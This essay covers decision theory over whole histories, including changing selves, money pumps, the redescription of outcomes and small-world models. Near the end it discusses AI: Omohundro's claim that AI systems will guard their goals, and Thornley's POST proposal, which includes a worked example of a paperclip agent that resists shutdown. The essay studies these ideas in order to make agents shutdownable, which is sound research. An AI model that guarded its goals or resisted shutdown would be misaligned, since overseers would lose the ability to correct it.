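If a big decision changes a person's values, she may be glad of it later only because of that change, so her gladness may not show that she chose well. Pettigrew reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this worry about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Someone nudged into a transformative experience may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience changed what she values.

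Heifetz and Minelli construct a case in which a person wouldn't regret either of two opposite choices. She first decides whether to get some education, which would reduce her loss if she later took on risky work and failed. The risky work has a 0.5 probability of success. If she stays uneducated, she will estimate that probability correctly, avoid the risk and have a utility of 0. If she gets some education, she will become more optimistic and put the probability at 0.7. She will then spend about half her time on the risky work and, by her own estimate, have an expected utility of 0.09 after paying for the education. She can't foresee that her outlook will change. Whichever she chooses, she will judge the choice by the outlook she then has and think it was correct.

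Heifetz and Minelli say that the uneducated person is in an aspiration trap, because she would have been happier with some education and wouldn't have regretted it. This is true in their sense of happiness, which depends on how good her prospects seem to her. They borrow this account of optimism from other economists and don't insist on it. But if we use the true probability of 0.5, the educated person's expected utility is about −0.09, lower than if she had stayed uneducated. Only her beliefs change in this example, so we can say who is mistaken. If her tastes had changed instead, she might be equally satisfied with either choice, and there might be no true probability to settle which was better.

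### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, so he asks her to promise that she won't consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

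He has a good reason to do this if he ranks whole histories, because they include his middle age. By his present ranking, a history in which he keeps the land is bad, even if by then he is happy to keep it. If he cared only about the next few months, he would have no reason to bind himself.

However, he may also change his mind because he learns something, for example that the peasants would have to sell the land to moneylenders and end up poorer. Suppose he values a successful gift at 10, a harmful one at −5, and keeping the land at 0.

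| What happens by middle age | Probability | Worth to him now if he binds himself | Worth to him now if he stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| He keeps his ideals and gives the land away | 0.3 | 10 | 10 |
| His ideals fade | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| He learns that the gift would do harm | 0.2 | −5 | 0 |

Binding himself is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and staying free is worth 3, so he should sign. If we swap the last two probabilities, binding himself is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and he should stay free. He wants to bind himself against fading ideals but not against better information, and the document would bind him in both cases. His wife can perhaps tell the two apart, so it would be better to ask her to refuse unless he has learned something that would have changed his mind when he was young.

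If his ideals do fade, then by his new ranking he ought to ask her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks that if he does ask, she could plausibly regard herself as still bound by her promise, as if she had made it to someone else. If the younger and older man really are different people, nobody has changed his mind, and the case is closer to a dispute between an heir and the person who wrote the will. If they are the same man, it is less clear why she should side with his younger self, who asked first, when his older self has to live without the land.

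### The book lover

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, applies similar reasoning to AI systems. He imagines an agent that loves books until a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had wanted. If the agent can foresee this change, it has a strong reason to prevent it.

Suppose the book lover ranks histories by how many books survive because of what it does. Without changes, it will save 1,000. It could modify itself to save 1,200, but with probability p the modification will reverse its goal, and it will burn 1,000 books that would otherwise have survived. The expected value of the modification is 1,200(1 − p) − 1,000p, which is more than 1,000 only if p is below 1/11. It should be much more willing to risk its speed than its goal, because if it becomes slower it will still save some books. Omohundro similarly expects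 such systems to think very carefully before they alter themselves.

His argument assumes a system that has definite goals for how the world will go and can predict what it would do if those goals were different. As with the nobleman, it doesn't show that the original goal is better than its replacement, since an agent that loved burning books would have just as much reason to protect that goal from change.

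### Giving other selves a say

The young nobleman treats his later preferences as an obstacle, but Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks they should count. He proposes that someone whose values change should combine her current credences with a weighted average of her past, present and future utilities. The University of Bristol's summary of his project compares this to combining many climate scientists' judgements into one judgement on future sea level.

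Suppose the young man assigns a utility of 10 to giving the land away and 0 to keeping it, while his older self would assign 0 to giving it away and 8 to keeping it. This assumes that we can measure both selves' utilities on the same scale, which is as difficult as comparing two people's utilities. If the younger self has weight w and the older self has weight 1 − w, giving the land away is worth 10w and keeping it is worth 8(1 − w), so he should give it away if w is above 4/9.

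The outcomes have to be detailed enough to include what both selves care about. The young man may care only whether the peasants get the land, but the older man may also care whether his daughter can go on living in the house. Pettigrew therefore averages utilities over possibilities that specify everything any of the selves cares about. A set of histories that is detailed enough for someone today may leave out differences that matter to her future self.

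If the nobleman uses the same weights at both ages and correctly predicts his later values when young, he will get the same answer both times. With equal weights, giving the land away is worth 5 and keeping it is worth 4. He would then have a fixed ranking of histories, although neither self would have chosen it. But in middle age he would have to give the land away even though all his preferences at that time favor keeping it. Anyone who thinks he should act on his preferences at the time will reject this, just as Thoma rejected Gauthier's advice to the tempted television viewer.

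The answer depends on the weights, and according to the Bristol summary, Pettigrew spends most of his book on how to set them. The book lover shows why this is hard. If its future book-burning self had equal weight and hated books twice as much as it now loves them, it ought to start burning them today. It seems absurd that the arsonist could bring this about just by making sure that his tampering would succeed. We could give zero weight to preferences that someone else has implanted. But the nobleman would also call his later conservatism a corruption, and we would need a way to judge that claim without simply taking his side.

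### Keeping a ranking and guarding it

Having a stable ranking is different from trying to keep it stable. The nobleman goes to great lengths to protect his ideals because he expects to lose them, though his document protects only the gift. Someone else might keep the same ranking all her life without ever having to defend it.

An agent with a stable ranking may also be happy to change her everyday tastes. Suppose Ola fundamentally cares only about getting what she wants at the time, whatever that is. If someone offers her a pill that will make her love her dull job, she should take it. The pill will change what she wants from her working day but not how she ranks histories, because she already ranked histories in which her wants change and she satisfies them above histories in which she stays frustrated.

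Sometimes a person's ranking even gives them a reason to replace it. Omohundro lists three exceptions to his claim that AI systems will preserve their goals. The first two are that a system might have a goal that refers to its own goals, or might need the space in which it stores them. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. Suppose a shopkeeper would lose 20 in a robbery, and hunting down the thief would cost him another 5 and recover nothing. The local thief knows that the shopkeeper has no interest in revenge. If the shopkeeper could make himself value revenge at more than 5, and let the thief see that he had, the thief would probably leave him alone. His present ranking therefore favors the change, even though he will willingly spend the 5 on revenge if the thief robs him anyway.

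## If any behaviour fits some ranking of histories, does the idea rule anything out?

A shopkeeper who spends money hunting down a thief and recovers nothing looks foolish until we learn that he values revenge. We could excuse any other behaviour in the same way, by supposing that the person prefers histories in which they behave like that. But if we can always do this, nobody can fail to maximise their utility, and the claim that someone's ranking of histories has stayed the same means very little.

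### A ranking for any conduct

Suppose Petra carries forty stones from one end of her garden to the other every morning and carries them back every afternoon. We can give a utility of 1 to every history in which she does exactly what she in fact does throughout her life, and 0 to all the others. As long as she will go on behaving this way, carrying the stones is worth 1 and doing anything else is worth 0, so she is maximising her utility. Her beliefs about the garden make no difference, because this ranking depends only on what she does, whatever the results.

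If someone's conduct depends on what she learns, we can build the ranking from her responses. For the patient, we could give 1 to histories in which she takes the white pill if the pharmacist doesn't call and the brown pill if he does, and 0 to the rest. This fits what she does just as well as a ranking that puts a quick recovery first. But suppose the pharmacist adds that he has run out of brown pills. We can work out from her original utilities that she will wait, because waiting is worth 6 and the white pill is now worth only 0.5. We can't work this out from the constructed ranking, because we would already have to know her response to this news to build it in.

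We can also fit a ranking to Rosa, who planned to wait for the larger reward and then took the smaller one. If her highest-ranked histories are those in which she makes that plan and abandons it, she never reversed a preference. In this sense, everyone has a single fixed ranking for life. This doesn't undermine the argument that news about means gives nobody grounds to rank histories differently, since that argument applies to any ranking, however strange. The problem is that we also want to use rankings to explain, and sometimes criticise, what people do.

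### Paying to go round in a circle

Decision theorists often argue that a set of preferences is irrational by showing that it would cost someone money. Suppose Dana would rather be in New York when she is in Chicago, in San Francisco when she is in New York, and in Chicago when she is in San Francisco. Each flight costs $100, so every time she completes the loop, she is back in Chicago with $300 less.

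In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist asks what exactly is bad about this. If Dana cares only about which city she is in, nothing is bad about it, because once she is back in Chicago everything she cares about is as it was, however many times she has gone round. If she also cares about money, we have to include it in the states. She then starts in "Chicago with $1,000" and ends in "Chicago with $700", which she likes less. But she loses only because nobody will give her the $300 back for nothing, a fact about the world that she could notice and plan around.

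The commenter who recommended comparing histories, fbacus, points out that Dana may like the history in which she keeps flying round. She would then be rational by the orthodox theory even though she pays for every circuit, because she is buying what she wants.

nostalgebraist doesn't accept this, because several famous arguments would then make no sense. Money pumps are one kind. Another is the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets at different times, each of which the person considers fair, that together guarantee her a loss. Leyla is open to one if she is disposed to think, on hearing a bad forecast, that the forecasters are due for a mistake. On Thursday, her credence in a bad forecast is 0.4, and her credence in sunshine given a bad forecast is 0.2. But a bookmaker knows that if the forecast is bad, her credence in sunshine will rise to 0.7.

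| | If the forecast is good | If the forecast is bad |
|---|---|---|
| On Thursday she bets on the forecast itself | −$20 | +$30 |
| On Thursday she sells a ticket that pays $100 if it is sunny, with the sale cancelled if the forecast is good | $0 | +$20 |
| On Friday she buys the ticket back | $0 | −$70 |
| Total | −$20 | −$20 |

Each price is fair by Leyla's credences at the time, and she loses $20 whatever the forecast. Philosophers use such cases to argue that people should conditionalise. But if she could reply that she likes histories in which she makes exactly these bets, the case would not support their argument.

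Nostalgebraist thinks that either decision theory is not about complete histories or decision theorists are confused about its subject. He also complains that when we label whole histories "A" and "B", we can no longer see what happens in them. Someone could want completely different things from one moment to the next without violating the theory. That would leave decision theorists little to discuss except whether the ranking has to be transitive.

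### Monday's shirt

fbacus replies that people make choices at different times about which histories will come about, and that we can still exploit someone whose preferences among sets of histories are cyclic. Imagine a man who likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays. He pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and another $1 to swap back every Monday. This costs him $104 a year, and he always ends up in the shirt he started with. But nobody is exploiting him. Each time, he prefers wearing the right shirt to keeping the dollar. Like Nadia, who wants quiet on weeknights and friends on Saturdays, he seems to change his mind only if we leave out the dates.

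Now suppose he has a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that day, he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. All three comparisons concern the same Monday, so a taste for different shirts on different days can't explain the cycle.

| Trade | Ticket he then holds | Money he then has |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Red | $10 |
| Swaps red for yellow | Yellow | $10 |
| Swaps yellow for green | Green | $10 |
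| Pays $1 to swap green for red | Red | $9 |

He now has the ticket he started with and a dollar less. He would have done better by his own ranking if he had refused every trade. His preferences are still about histories, but in large sets, such as all the histories in which he wears red next Monday and has $10.

This works only if he cares about nothing except which shirt he wears on which day and having more money. His preference for red over green must also be strong enough to outweigh the loss of a dollar, and the trades he has already made must not affect whether he wants the next one. If he instead enjoys swapping tickets and values each swap at 40 cents, the three swaps are worth $1.20 to him, and he comes out 20 cents ahead. fbacus thinks it is fairly safe to assume that people don't care about the trades themselves. This is plausible for shirt tickets, but not for the mother with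 one treat and two children, who cares very much whether she has already tossed the coin.

If someone enjoys going round a cycle, fbacus suggests offering her choices about whether she will be able to do so in the future. If her preferences among those prospects are cyclic too, we can exploit them in the same way. She would avoid this only if she enjoyed the new trades as well.

The man might also avoid losing money by planning ahead. Suppose he knows which trades are coming. When he holds the yellow ticket, he can work out that if he takes the green one, he will then pay a dollar to get back to red. So his choice is between keeping yellow and ending up with red and a dollar less, and he keeps yellow.

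But there are money pumps that work on people who plan. Suppose he starts with the red ticket again, and knows that he will get up to three offers:

1. He can pay $1 to keep the red ticket and receive no more offers.
2. If he declines, he can swap it for a green ticket and receive no more offers.
3. If he declines that too, he can swap it for a yellow ticket or keep it.

He reasons backwards from the third offer, where he would take yellow because he prefers it to red. At the second offer he would therefore be choosing between green and yellow, and he would take green. So at the first he is choosing between red with a dollar less and green, and he pays the dollar. He could have kept the red ticket without paying by declining all three offers.

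He would avoid this if he kept to a plan of declining every offer. But he can't call that his best plan, because he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. In a footnote, nostalgebraist suggests that this may be the real objection to cyclic preferences, since it is unclear what someone who has them should plan for. Another commenter on the post makes a similar point without mentioning trades. If we ask someone with cyclic preferences to pick one of the three things, she will want to change her answer as soon as she gives it. The same would be true if she were choosing among three complete histories. Even so, we can say that her preferences are cyclic only if we know that the outcome she prefers in one comparison is the same one she rejects in another.

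### When are two outcomes the same?

The philosopher John Broome gives the example of Maurice, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses at length. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to refuse. (If he refuses the mountains in order to see Rome, he considers himself cultured, not cowardly.)

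If the outcomes are "home", "Rome" and "mountains", his preferences are cyclic. But he dislikes staying at home only when it is cowardly, so we can count cowardly and non-cowardly stays at home as separate outcomes. Suppose the first has a utility of 0 and the second has a utility of 3.

| What Maurice can choose between | What he chooses | Utility | Utility of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
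| Home or Rome | Home | 3 | 2 |
| Rome or mountains | Rome | 2 | 1 |
| Home or mountains | Mountains | 1 | 0 |

Now there is no cycle. If we start from complete histories, we don't need to redescribe the outcomes, because a history in which he stays home after refusing the mountains already differs from one in which he stays home after refusing Rome.

Unfortunately, this works for everyone. Filipović describes Herb, who buys shares only to get a higher return. Herb chooses Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. We can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", which he ranks first, and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", which he ranks last. We could break any cycle this way, so transitivity would not rule out any pattern of choices.

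Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also states this as a requirement to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. The second version suits complete histories better, because any two of them differ in some respect. It requires Herb to be indifferent between buying Fiat after turning down Renault and buying Fiat after turning down Volkswagen. But he ranks the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second, so he can't satisfy both this requirement and transitivity. Maurice can satisfy both if cowardice really makes staying at home worse. The mother can too, since it is surely rational to care whether a toss was fair. It is hard to think of anything that would justify Petra's ranking, which puts some histories above others just because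 they contain what she in fact does.

The drawback is that we have to make claims about what is worth caring about. Followers of Hume can't accept this, since they think no preference is irrational by itself. Broome intends this result. He argues that they must either give up their view or allow people to have any pattern of preferences among the things they can choose.

Filipović objects that it is often unclear which differences count. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains if he stayed at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to distinguish the outcomes, we need to explain why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat isn't, and we may end up with a list of permitted feelings. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that obviously matters to him.

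James Dreier tries to do without such claims by asking about choices that a person can only imagine. Maurice's ranking puts staying at home without cowardice above mountaineering. He can never choose between these, because staying at home would be cowardly if he could go mountaineering, but he can imagine what he would prefer if staying at home were not cowardly. If he would still prefer mountaineering, his preferences are cyclic. Filipović replies that Herb could easily pass this test by adding that he likes "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" better than Volkswagen.

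Still, preferences like these can have practical consequences. If a friend invites Maurice to Rome, he will stay at home, which is worth 3 to him. If she invites him mountaineering, he will go, which is worth 1. So he should hope that she suggests Rome, and should be willing to pay to make this more likely, unless he would consider that cowardly too. If he hopes for mountaineering instead, he doesn't have the ranking he claims to have.

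We can test what Herb says in a similar way. Fiat shares bring the same return whatever he turned down to buy them, so if he cares only about returns, he should be indifferent between the two ways of buying Fiat. If he isn't, we can call his preferences inconsistent without appealing to Broome. If he insists that he hates buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, then he has a second aim, and we should expect him to give up some of his return for it, perhaps by paying a broker to offer him Renault instead of Volkswagen. Someone strange enough could pass every such test, and we would then have to decide whether to call him irrational or just unusual. But most people who make up an excuse for one choice will not be willing to apply it to all their other choices.

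Filipović suggests giving up these finer descriptions and accepting that transitivity is a requirement only in some domains. Transitivity might then apply to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays, so we could criticise Herb and excuse Maurice. But we would still need to know which domain a choice belongs to, and that seems to depend on what it is reasonable to care about there.

### Cake, tea and a certain $500,000

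In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021), Baccelli and Mongin consider two cases from Amartya Sen. A guest who can take a small, a medium or a large piece of cake takes the medium one. If there are only a small and a medium piece, she takes the small one. She violates a condition even more basic than transitivity: if she chooses the medium piece from all three, she should still choose it when we take away a piece she didn't choose. In the other case, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if he offers her a choice between tea and cocaine.

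The woman invited to tea has learned something about her acquaintance. Suppose tea with an ordinary acquaintance is worth 5 to her, tea with a cocaine user −10, and staying at home 0. If her credence that he uses cocaine is 0.05, the visit is worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25, so she goes. Once he offers her cocaine, her credence is close to 1 and the visit is worth about −10. Her ranking of histories stays the same throughout, and we need not assume she cares for its own sake about what else was on offer.

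The guest has no such news and takes the second-largest piece to be polite. We could describe her options as "the medium piece, leaving the small one" and "the medium piece, leaving the small one and the large one". But then the two plates have no options in common, so the condition never applies and anyone would satisfy it, whatever they chose. Baccelli and Mongin argue that principles like Broome's don't solve this problem. Politeness may be an excellent reason to distinguish the outcomes, but the condition still holds only because the plates share no options.

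They propose instead developing each redescription into a proper theory and checking whether it does what its defenders want. Savage's original preferences, which the economist Maurice Allais defended as rational, are a good test. Suppose $2,500,000 has a utility of 15, $500,000 has a utility of 10, and nothing has a utility of 0, or −50 if it comes after turning down a certain $500,000. In the first choice, the certain money has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 15 + 0.89 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.9. In the second, an 11 per cent chance of the smaller prize has an expected utility of 1.1 and a 10 per cent chance of the larger one has 1.5. Someone with these utilities would maximise her expected utility by choosing as Savage originally did, taking the certain money in the first choice and the chance of the larger prize in the second.

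Numbers that fit two choices are easy to find, but a theory also has to specify how much someone would regret other refusals. When Baccelli and Mongin develop the redescription using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they can keep the axiom that Allais attacked or reproduce the choices he defended, but not both. They think we eventually have to decide whether to defend the axioms or the choices that violate them.

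### Coherence and shutdown in AI systems

AI safety researchers have had much the same dispute. Some expected advanced AI systems to pursue goals single-mindedly, reasoning that people could exploit any system that didn't maximise expected utility. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. The theorems behind the argument, known as coherence theorems, show that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. But we can apply them to preferences among histories, so even a robot that does nothing but twitch counts as maximising expected utility if we assign the highest utility to the histories in which it twitches.

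Others replied that nobody had meant to include such utility functions. Shah agreed, but said that the argument then depends on an intuition about what AI systems will care about, which the mathematics doesn't provide. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post defended the intuition. He accepted that having a utility function is trivial unless it concerns something like the state of the world at a future time. But he expected people to build AI systems that care about such states, because people care about them and because the systems would be powerful. If he is right, we should expect goal-directed AI systems because developers will want them, not because a theorem requires them.

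Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, asks which preferences we should give an AI system so that it won't resist being shut down. He proposes Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly the agent's life, a sequence of states and actions that ends when someone shuts the agent down. An agent with these preferences might prefer a ten-step life with more paperclips to a ten-step life with fewer, but would have no preference between any ten-step life and any eleven-step life. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

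We can't represent such preferences by giving each life a utility. Suppose an agent has no preference between a short life and either of two long ones, but prefers the long life with more paperclips to the other. If lacking a preference meant having equal utilities, both long lives would have the same utility as the short one, but the long life with more paperclips must have a higher utility than the other. Thornley argues that incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

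Suppose an agent that likes paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a one-step life | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Paperclips in a one-step life | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of a two-step life | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Paperclips in a two-step life | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips will resist shutdown. But Thornley's agent has no preference for a longer life, and for each length of life it makes one more paperclip if it allows shutdown. He proves that it will allow shutdown, assuming it never gives anything up to make one outcome more likely than another when it has no preference between them. The proof covers only cases in which the agent would have to give something up to resist. Unlike the ranking we made up for Petra, POST rules out a lot of behaviour,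 even though it doesn't specify what the agent should want from a life of a given length.

Money pumps are a threat here too. The agent might swap Y⁺ for X, and then X for Y, and end up with fewer paperclips than it could have had in a life of the same length. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but he thinks an engineer only needs it to be possible. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents to choose at random between lives of different lengths by giving them less reward when they keep choosing the same length. They found that this worked well, but those agents were far too simple to show how a system capable of resisting shutdown would respond to the same training.

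## Can a finite mind have preferences over complete histories?

We could list and rank every possible life of an agent that lives for one or two steps. Nobody could do this for a person's life, let alone for the history of the world. nostalgebraist objects that, outside science fiction, nobody has to choose between two complete accounts of the rest of their life. He says he would find such a choice very hard and could make it only by combining his preferences about the particular events in each life, which are the preferences he uses to make real decisions.

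Nobody faces a choice between complete histories, but that is not much of a problem. When Nadia decides whether to leave her diary at home, we can describe her as choosing between two ways of spreading her credence over sets of histories. The more serious objection is that most of her ranking of histories may not exist until someone works it out.

### Indifference and indecision

fbacus, who defended histories against nostalgebraist, replies that people have more of the ranking than they realise. He has no feelings about what state the universe was in five billion years ago. But he knows that he is indifferent to it, just as he knows that he would rather have $100 than $10. A short rule can also rank more histories than anyone could ever consider. Most of us can tell which of two whole numbers is larger even if nobody has written either of them down before.

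However, being indifferent is different from being undecided. Suppose Hana has no preference between a history in which she becomes a doctor in her home town and one in which she spends her life at sea, and adding a free cup of coffee to the life at sea wouldn't change that. She is undecided rather than indifferent, like the person choosing between pistachio and mint ice cream in Thornley's example.

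Coarse-graining removes differences that Hana doesn't care about, but it doesn't help her compare two lives that differ in many ways she does care about, so her ranking may have gaps. News about means still gives her no grounds to reverse the preferences she has. But if she finally decides that she prefers the sea, she fills a gap, which changes her ranking without reversing any preference she already had.

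### Small worlds and grand worlds

Savage distinguished a small world, a simplified model of a decision, from the grand world, the complete picture. He explained the difference with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, someone is in a small world if she can always look before she leaps, and in a large one if she cannot cross some bridges before she comes to them. Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds.

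But relying on a small world can lead to a bad decision. Suppose Hana has to get to a wedding by night train or by plane, and her model has only two outcomes, arriving on time and arriving late. Her credence that she will be on time is 0.9 for the train and 0.8 for the plane. If being late is worth 0, the train has the higher expected value whatever positive value she puts on being on time. Now suppose she also cares whether she arrives exhausted, so that being on time is worth 12 if she is rested and 6 if she is exhausted.

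| | Night train | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that she will be on time | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Credence that she will be exhausted, if on time | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average value of being on time | 9 | 11.4 |
| Expected utility | 8.1 | 9.12 |

She should fly. The small world misled her because being on time is worth more if she gets there by plane.

If she were equally likely to be exhausted either way, being on time would be worth 9 by train and 9 by plane. The train would come out ahead, 8.1 to 7.2, as the simple model says. So Hana can safely treat a set of histories as one outcome even if she cares about the differences within it, as long as its average value is the same whichever option leads to it. In symbols, for every outcome O and option A, we need

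V(O and A) = V(O).

Even when this condition fails, she may get the right answer. Here the train is still the better choice as long as her credence that she would arrive exhausted if she flew is above about 0.31. But she can't know that without looking at the finer model.

*Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* describes a related condition that Lewis used. He called a set of states rich if an act and a state together describe the outcome so fully that adding a hypothesis about what depends on the agent's choice would not change the outcome's value.

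In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) points out that Savage's formula is guaranteed to give the right answer only in grand-world decisions, but people face only small-world ones. He therefore thinks that any reasonable theory needs a formula that gives the same answer however we divide up the possibilities. Jeffrey's formula does, because it values each outcome together with the option that leads to it. Hana can keep her two outcomes if she values "on time by train" at 9 and "on time by plane" at 11.4.

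She might reach those figures without thinking about exhaustion, by asking herself how good it would be to arrive on time by plane. If she answers 10, and then gets 11.4 when she considers exhaustion separately, Jeffrey's theory requires her to make the values agree but does not specify which one to change. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concludes that people construct small worlds, and the preferences in them, as they deliberate. He regards an expected utility calculation as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance and may or may not be convincing.

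Any finite mind has to leave things out, whatever method it uses, so that need is not by itself a reason to give up on probabilities and utilities. Greco (2023) makes this point in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, replying to supporters of a rival theory on which people decide by means of narratives. Greco accuses them of a double standard because they criticise probabilistic theories for failing in the grand world while praising their own for how it handles small ones.

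### Adding up moments

Perhaps Hana could build her ranking from smaller judgements, as nostalgebraist suggests. The simplest way is to give each moment a value and add the values up. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive states in history w, then

u(w) = v(s₁) + v(s₂) + v(s₃) + …

This assumes separability across time, meaning that what a moment contributes does not depend on what happens at other moments. Mia's love of variety violates this assumption. Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* describes another problem that arises when a choice affects how many moments there will be.

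Suppose one life has a single stage worth 10, and another has eleven barely tolerable stages worth 1 each. Their totals are 10 and 11, so the formula ranks the long, dull life higher. Schwarz thinks it is surely not irrational to prefer the short, happy one. The ranking also depends on where we put zero, although the zero of a utility scale is supposed to be arbitrary. If we subtract 2 from every stage, the short life is worth 8 and the long one −11. Every plan for Mia's holiday lasted ten nights, so subtracting 2 from each night would have lowered every total by 20 and left the ranking unchanged.

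We could give zero a meaning by assigning it to a stage that makes a life neither better nor worse. But we would still have to say that a long enough life of barely tolerable stages is better than any short, happy life.

Averaging avoids both problems but creates others. It ranks a long life of stages worth −10 above a single stage worth −11. And if someone has already had six stages worth 10, adding one miserable stage worth −5 gives an average of about 7.9, while adding three acceptable stages worth 3 gives about 7.7, so on this view she should choose the miserable ending. Schwarz grants that a person might have these preferences but denies that rationality requires them.

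Schwarz concludes that we should assign utility to the whole sequence, as a measure of how the agent now ranks it against other sequences. This utility need not combine how much she will like each stage when she gets there. This approach is compatible with any view about how a life should go, but it doesn't help Hana form one. If she knows how good every stage of two lives would be but hasn't decided whether to add those values, average them or do something else, she may still have no preference between the lives.

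Hana doesn't have to build all her preferences from moments, though. People can think about things on very different scales in thoughts of about the same short length. Hana may want humanity to survive, hope never to betray her friends, and want a blue sofa. Each of these restricts how she can rank complete histories. Fitting them together when they conflict is hard, and she may never have tried.

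### What people take for granted

People also leave things out without realising they matter. Stuart Armstrong thinks we hold our preferences in partial models, simplified pictures in which a few features stand out and we take the rest for granted.

One of Armstrong's examples is a religious believer who longs to sing God's praises in heaven. He assumes for the sake of the example that there is no God. Her wish probably combines several others, such as for humility, holiness, ecstasy and the chance to express gratitude. Someone could satisfy some of these without God, but not her wish to thank God in particular. She also assumes that she will still be herself in heaven, but hardly anyone could enjoy singing hymns for more than a few hours. To want to do it for ever, she would have to change so much that her sense of humour and her favourite films would no longer matter.

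Armstrong finds a similar flaw in his own wish for a world where people spontaneously help each other with their problems. He had assumed that this would work as well as markets do. If he keeps the wish after noticing the assumption, he no longer considers the wish mistaken.

If the believer had already ranked heaven with her personality intact against heaven without it, she would only have learned which of them to expect. Like Ines when she read about the gang, she would change her mind about a loosely described outcome while keeping her ranking of the more detailed ones. But she may never have considered the second kind of heaven, in which case she has no earlier preference to apply and has to form one after the discovery. An observer who sees her lose interest in heaven can't easily tell which of these has happened, and she may not be able to either.

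### A button that nobody may ever press

So far, we have supposed that if someone gave Hana a complete history, she could work out what it was worth to her. Abram Demski questions this in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), where he criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent's preferences assign a number to each world, and a computer program could work out that number. If the agent cares about beauty and the description mentions only quarks, her utility function would then have to include a way of detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

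In Demski's example, there is a button, and history never ends. Pressing the button is worth 10 on any day, and a history in which nobody ever presses it is worth −10. We can write each history as an endless string of digits, with a 0 for each day before someone presses the button and a 1 for the day they press it.

Suppose a program could work out the value of any such string to within 1, and always finished.

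1. We give it the string that consists entirely of zeros. It has to print a number between −11 and −9 and stop.
2. It can read only finitely many digits before it stops. Say it reads the first N.
3. We now give it a string with N zeros followed by a 1. It reads the same N digits and prints the same number.
4. But in that history someone presses the button on day N + 1, so the value is 10, and the program is wrong.

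So no such program exists. The same reasoning shows that any computable utility function over endless histories must be continuous. Roughly, this means that for any margin of error, some finite part of each history must determine the history's value to within that margin. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because after any number of days without a press, the value could still be 10 or −10.

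Some commenters on Demski's post think this is no reason to worry. A general can tell which of two moves makes victory more likely without calculating the value of every possible war, and nobody needs to plan how to spend a $100 bill before picking it up. Demski answers that such shortcuts may have to be learned from feedback, as they are in programs that play Go, and that this feedback requires evaluating some finished games. Another commenter sees no reason why what we want should be easy to compute. Our brains may only approximate it. One could object that a person's preferences come from her own judgements, and a finite mind can't make judgements that no program could.

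The utility would also be easy to compute if we described the history differently. Only two outcomes matter, "someone presses it" and "nobody ever does", and it's easy to remember which is better. So the example shows only that a finite mind can't always apply this preference to a history it receives one day at a time, not that it can't have the preference.

In practice, the agent only needs a credence that someone will press the button. Suppose she starts with a credence of 1/4 that nobody ever will, and spreads the rest over the days, with 3/8 on the first day, 3/16 on the second, and so on. Her prospects are worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. After three days without a press, her credence that nobody ever will has risen to 8/11, and her prospects are worth about −4.5. She can calculate both values easily. If she can press the button herself, she will do so at once, because that is worth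 10.

One reviewer of Demski's post replies that the credence can be impossible to compute too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day. The probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program ever stops, which is called Chaitin's constant. No program can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy. We can raise our lower bound by running more programs for longer, but we can't tell how far it is below the true value. The reviewer also doubts that we need preferences like the one about the button.

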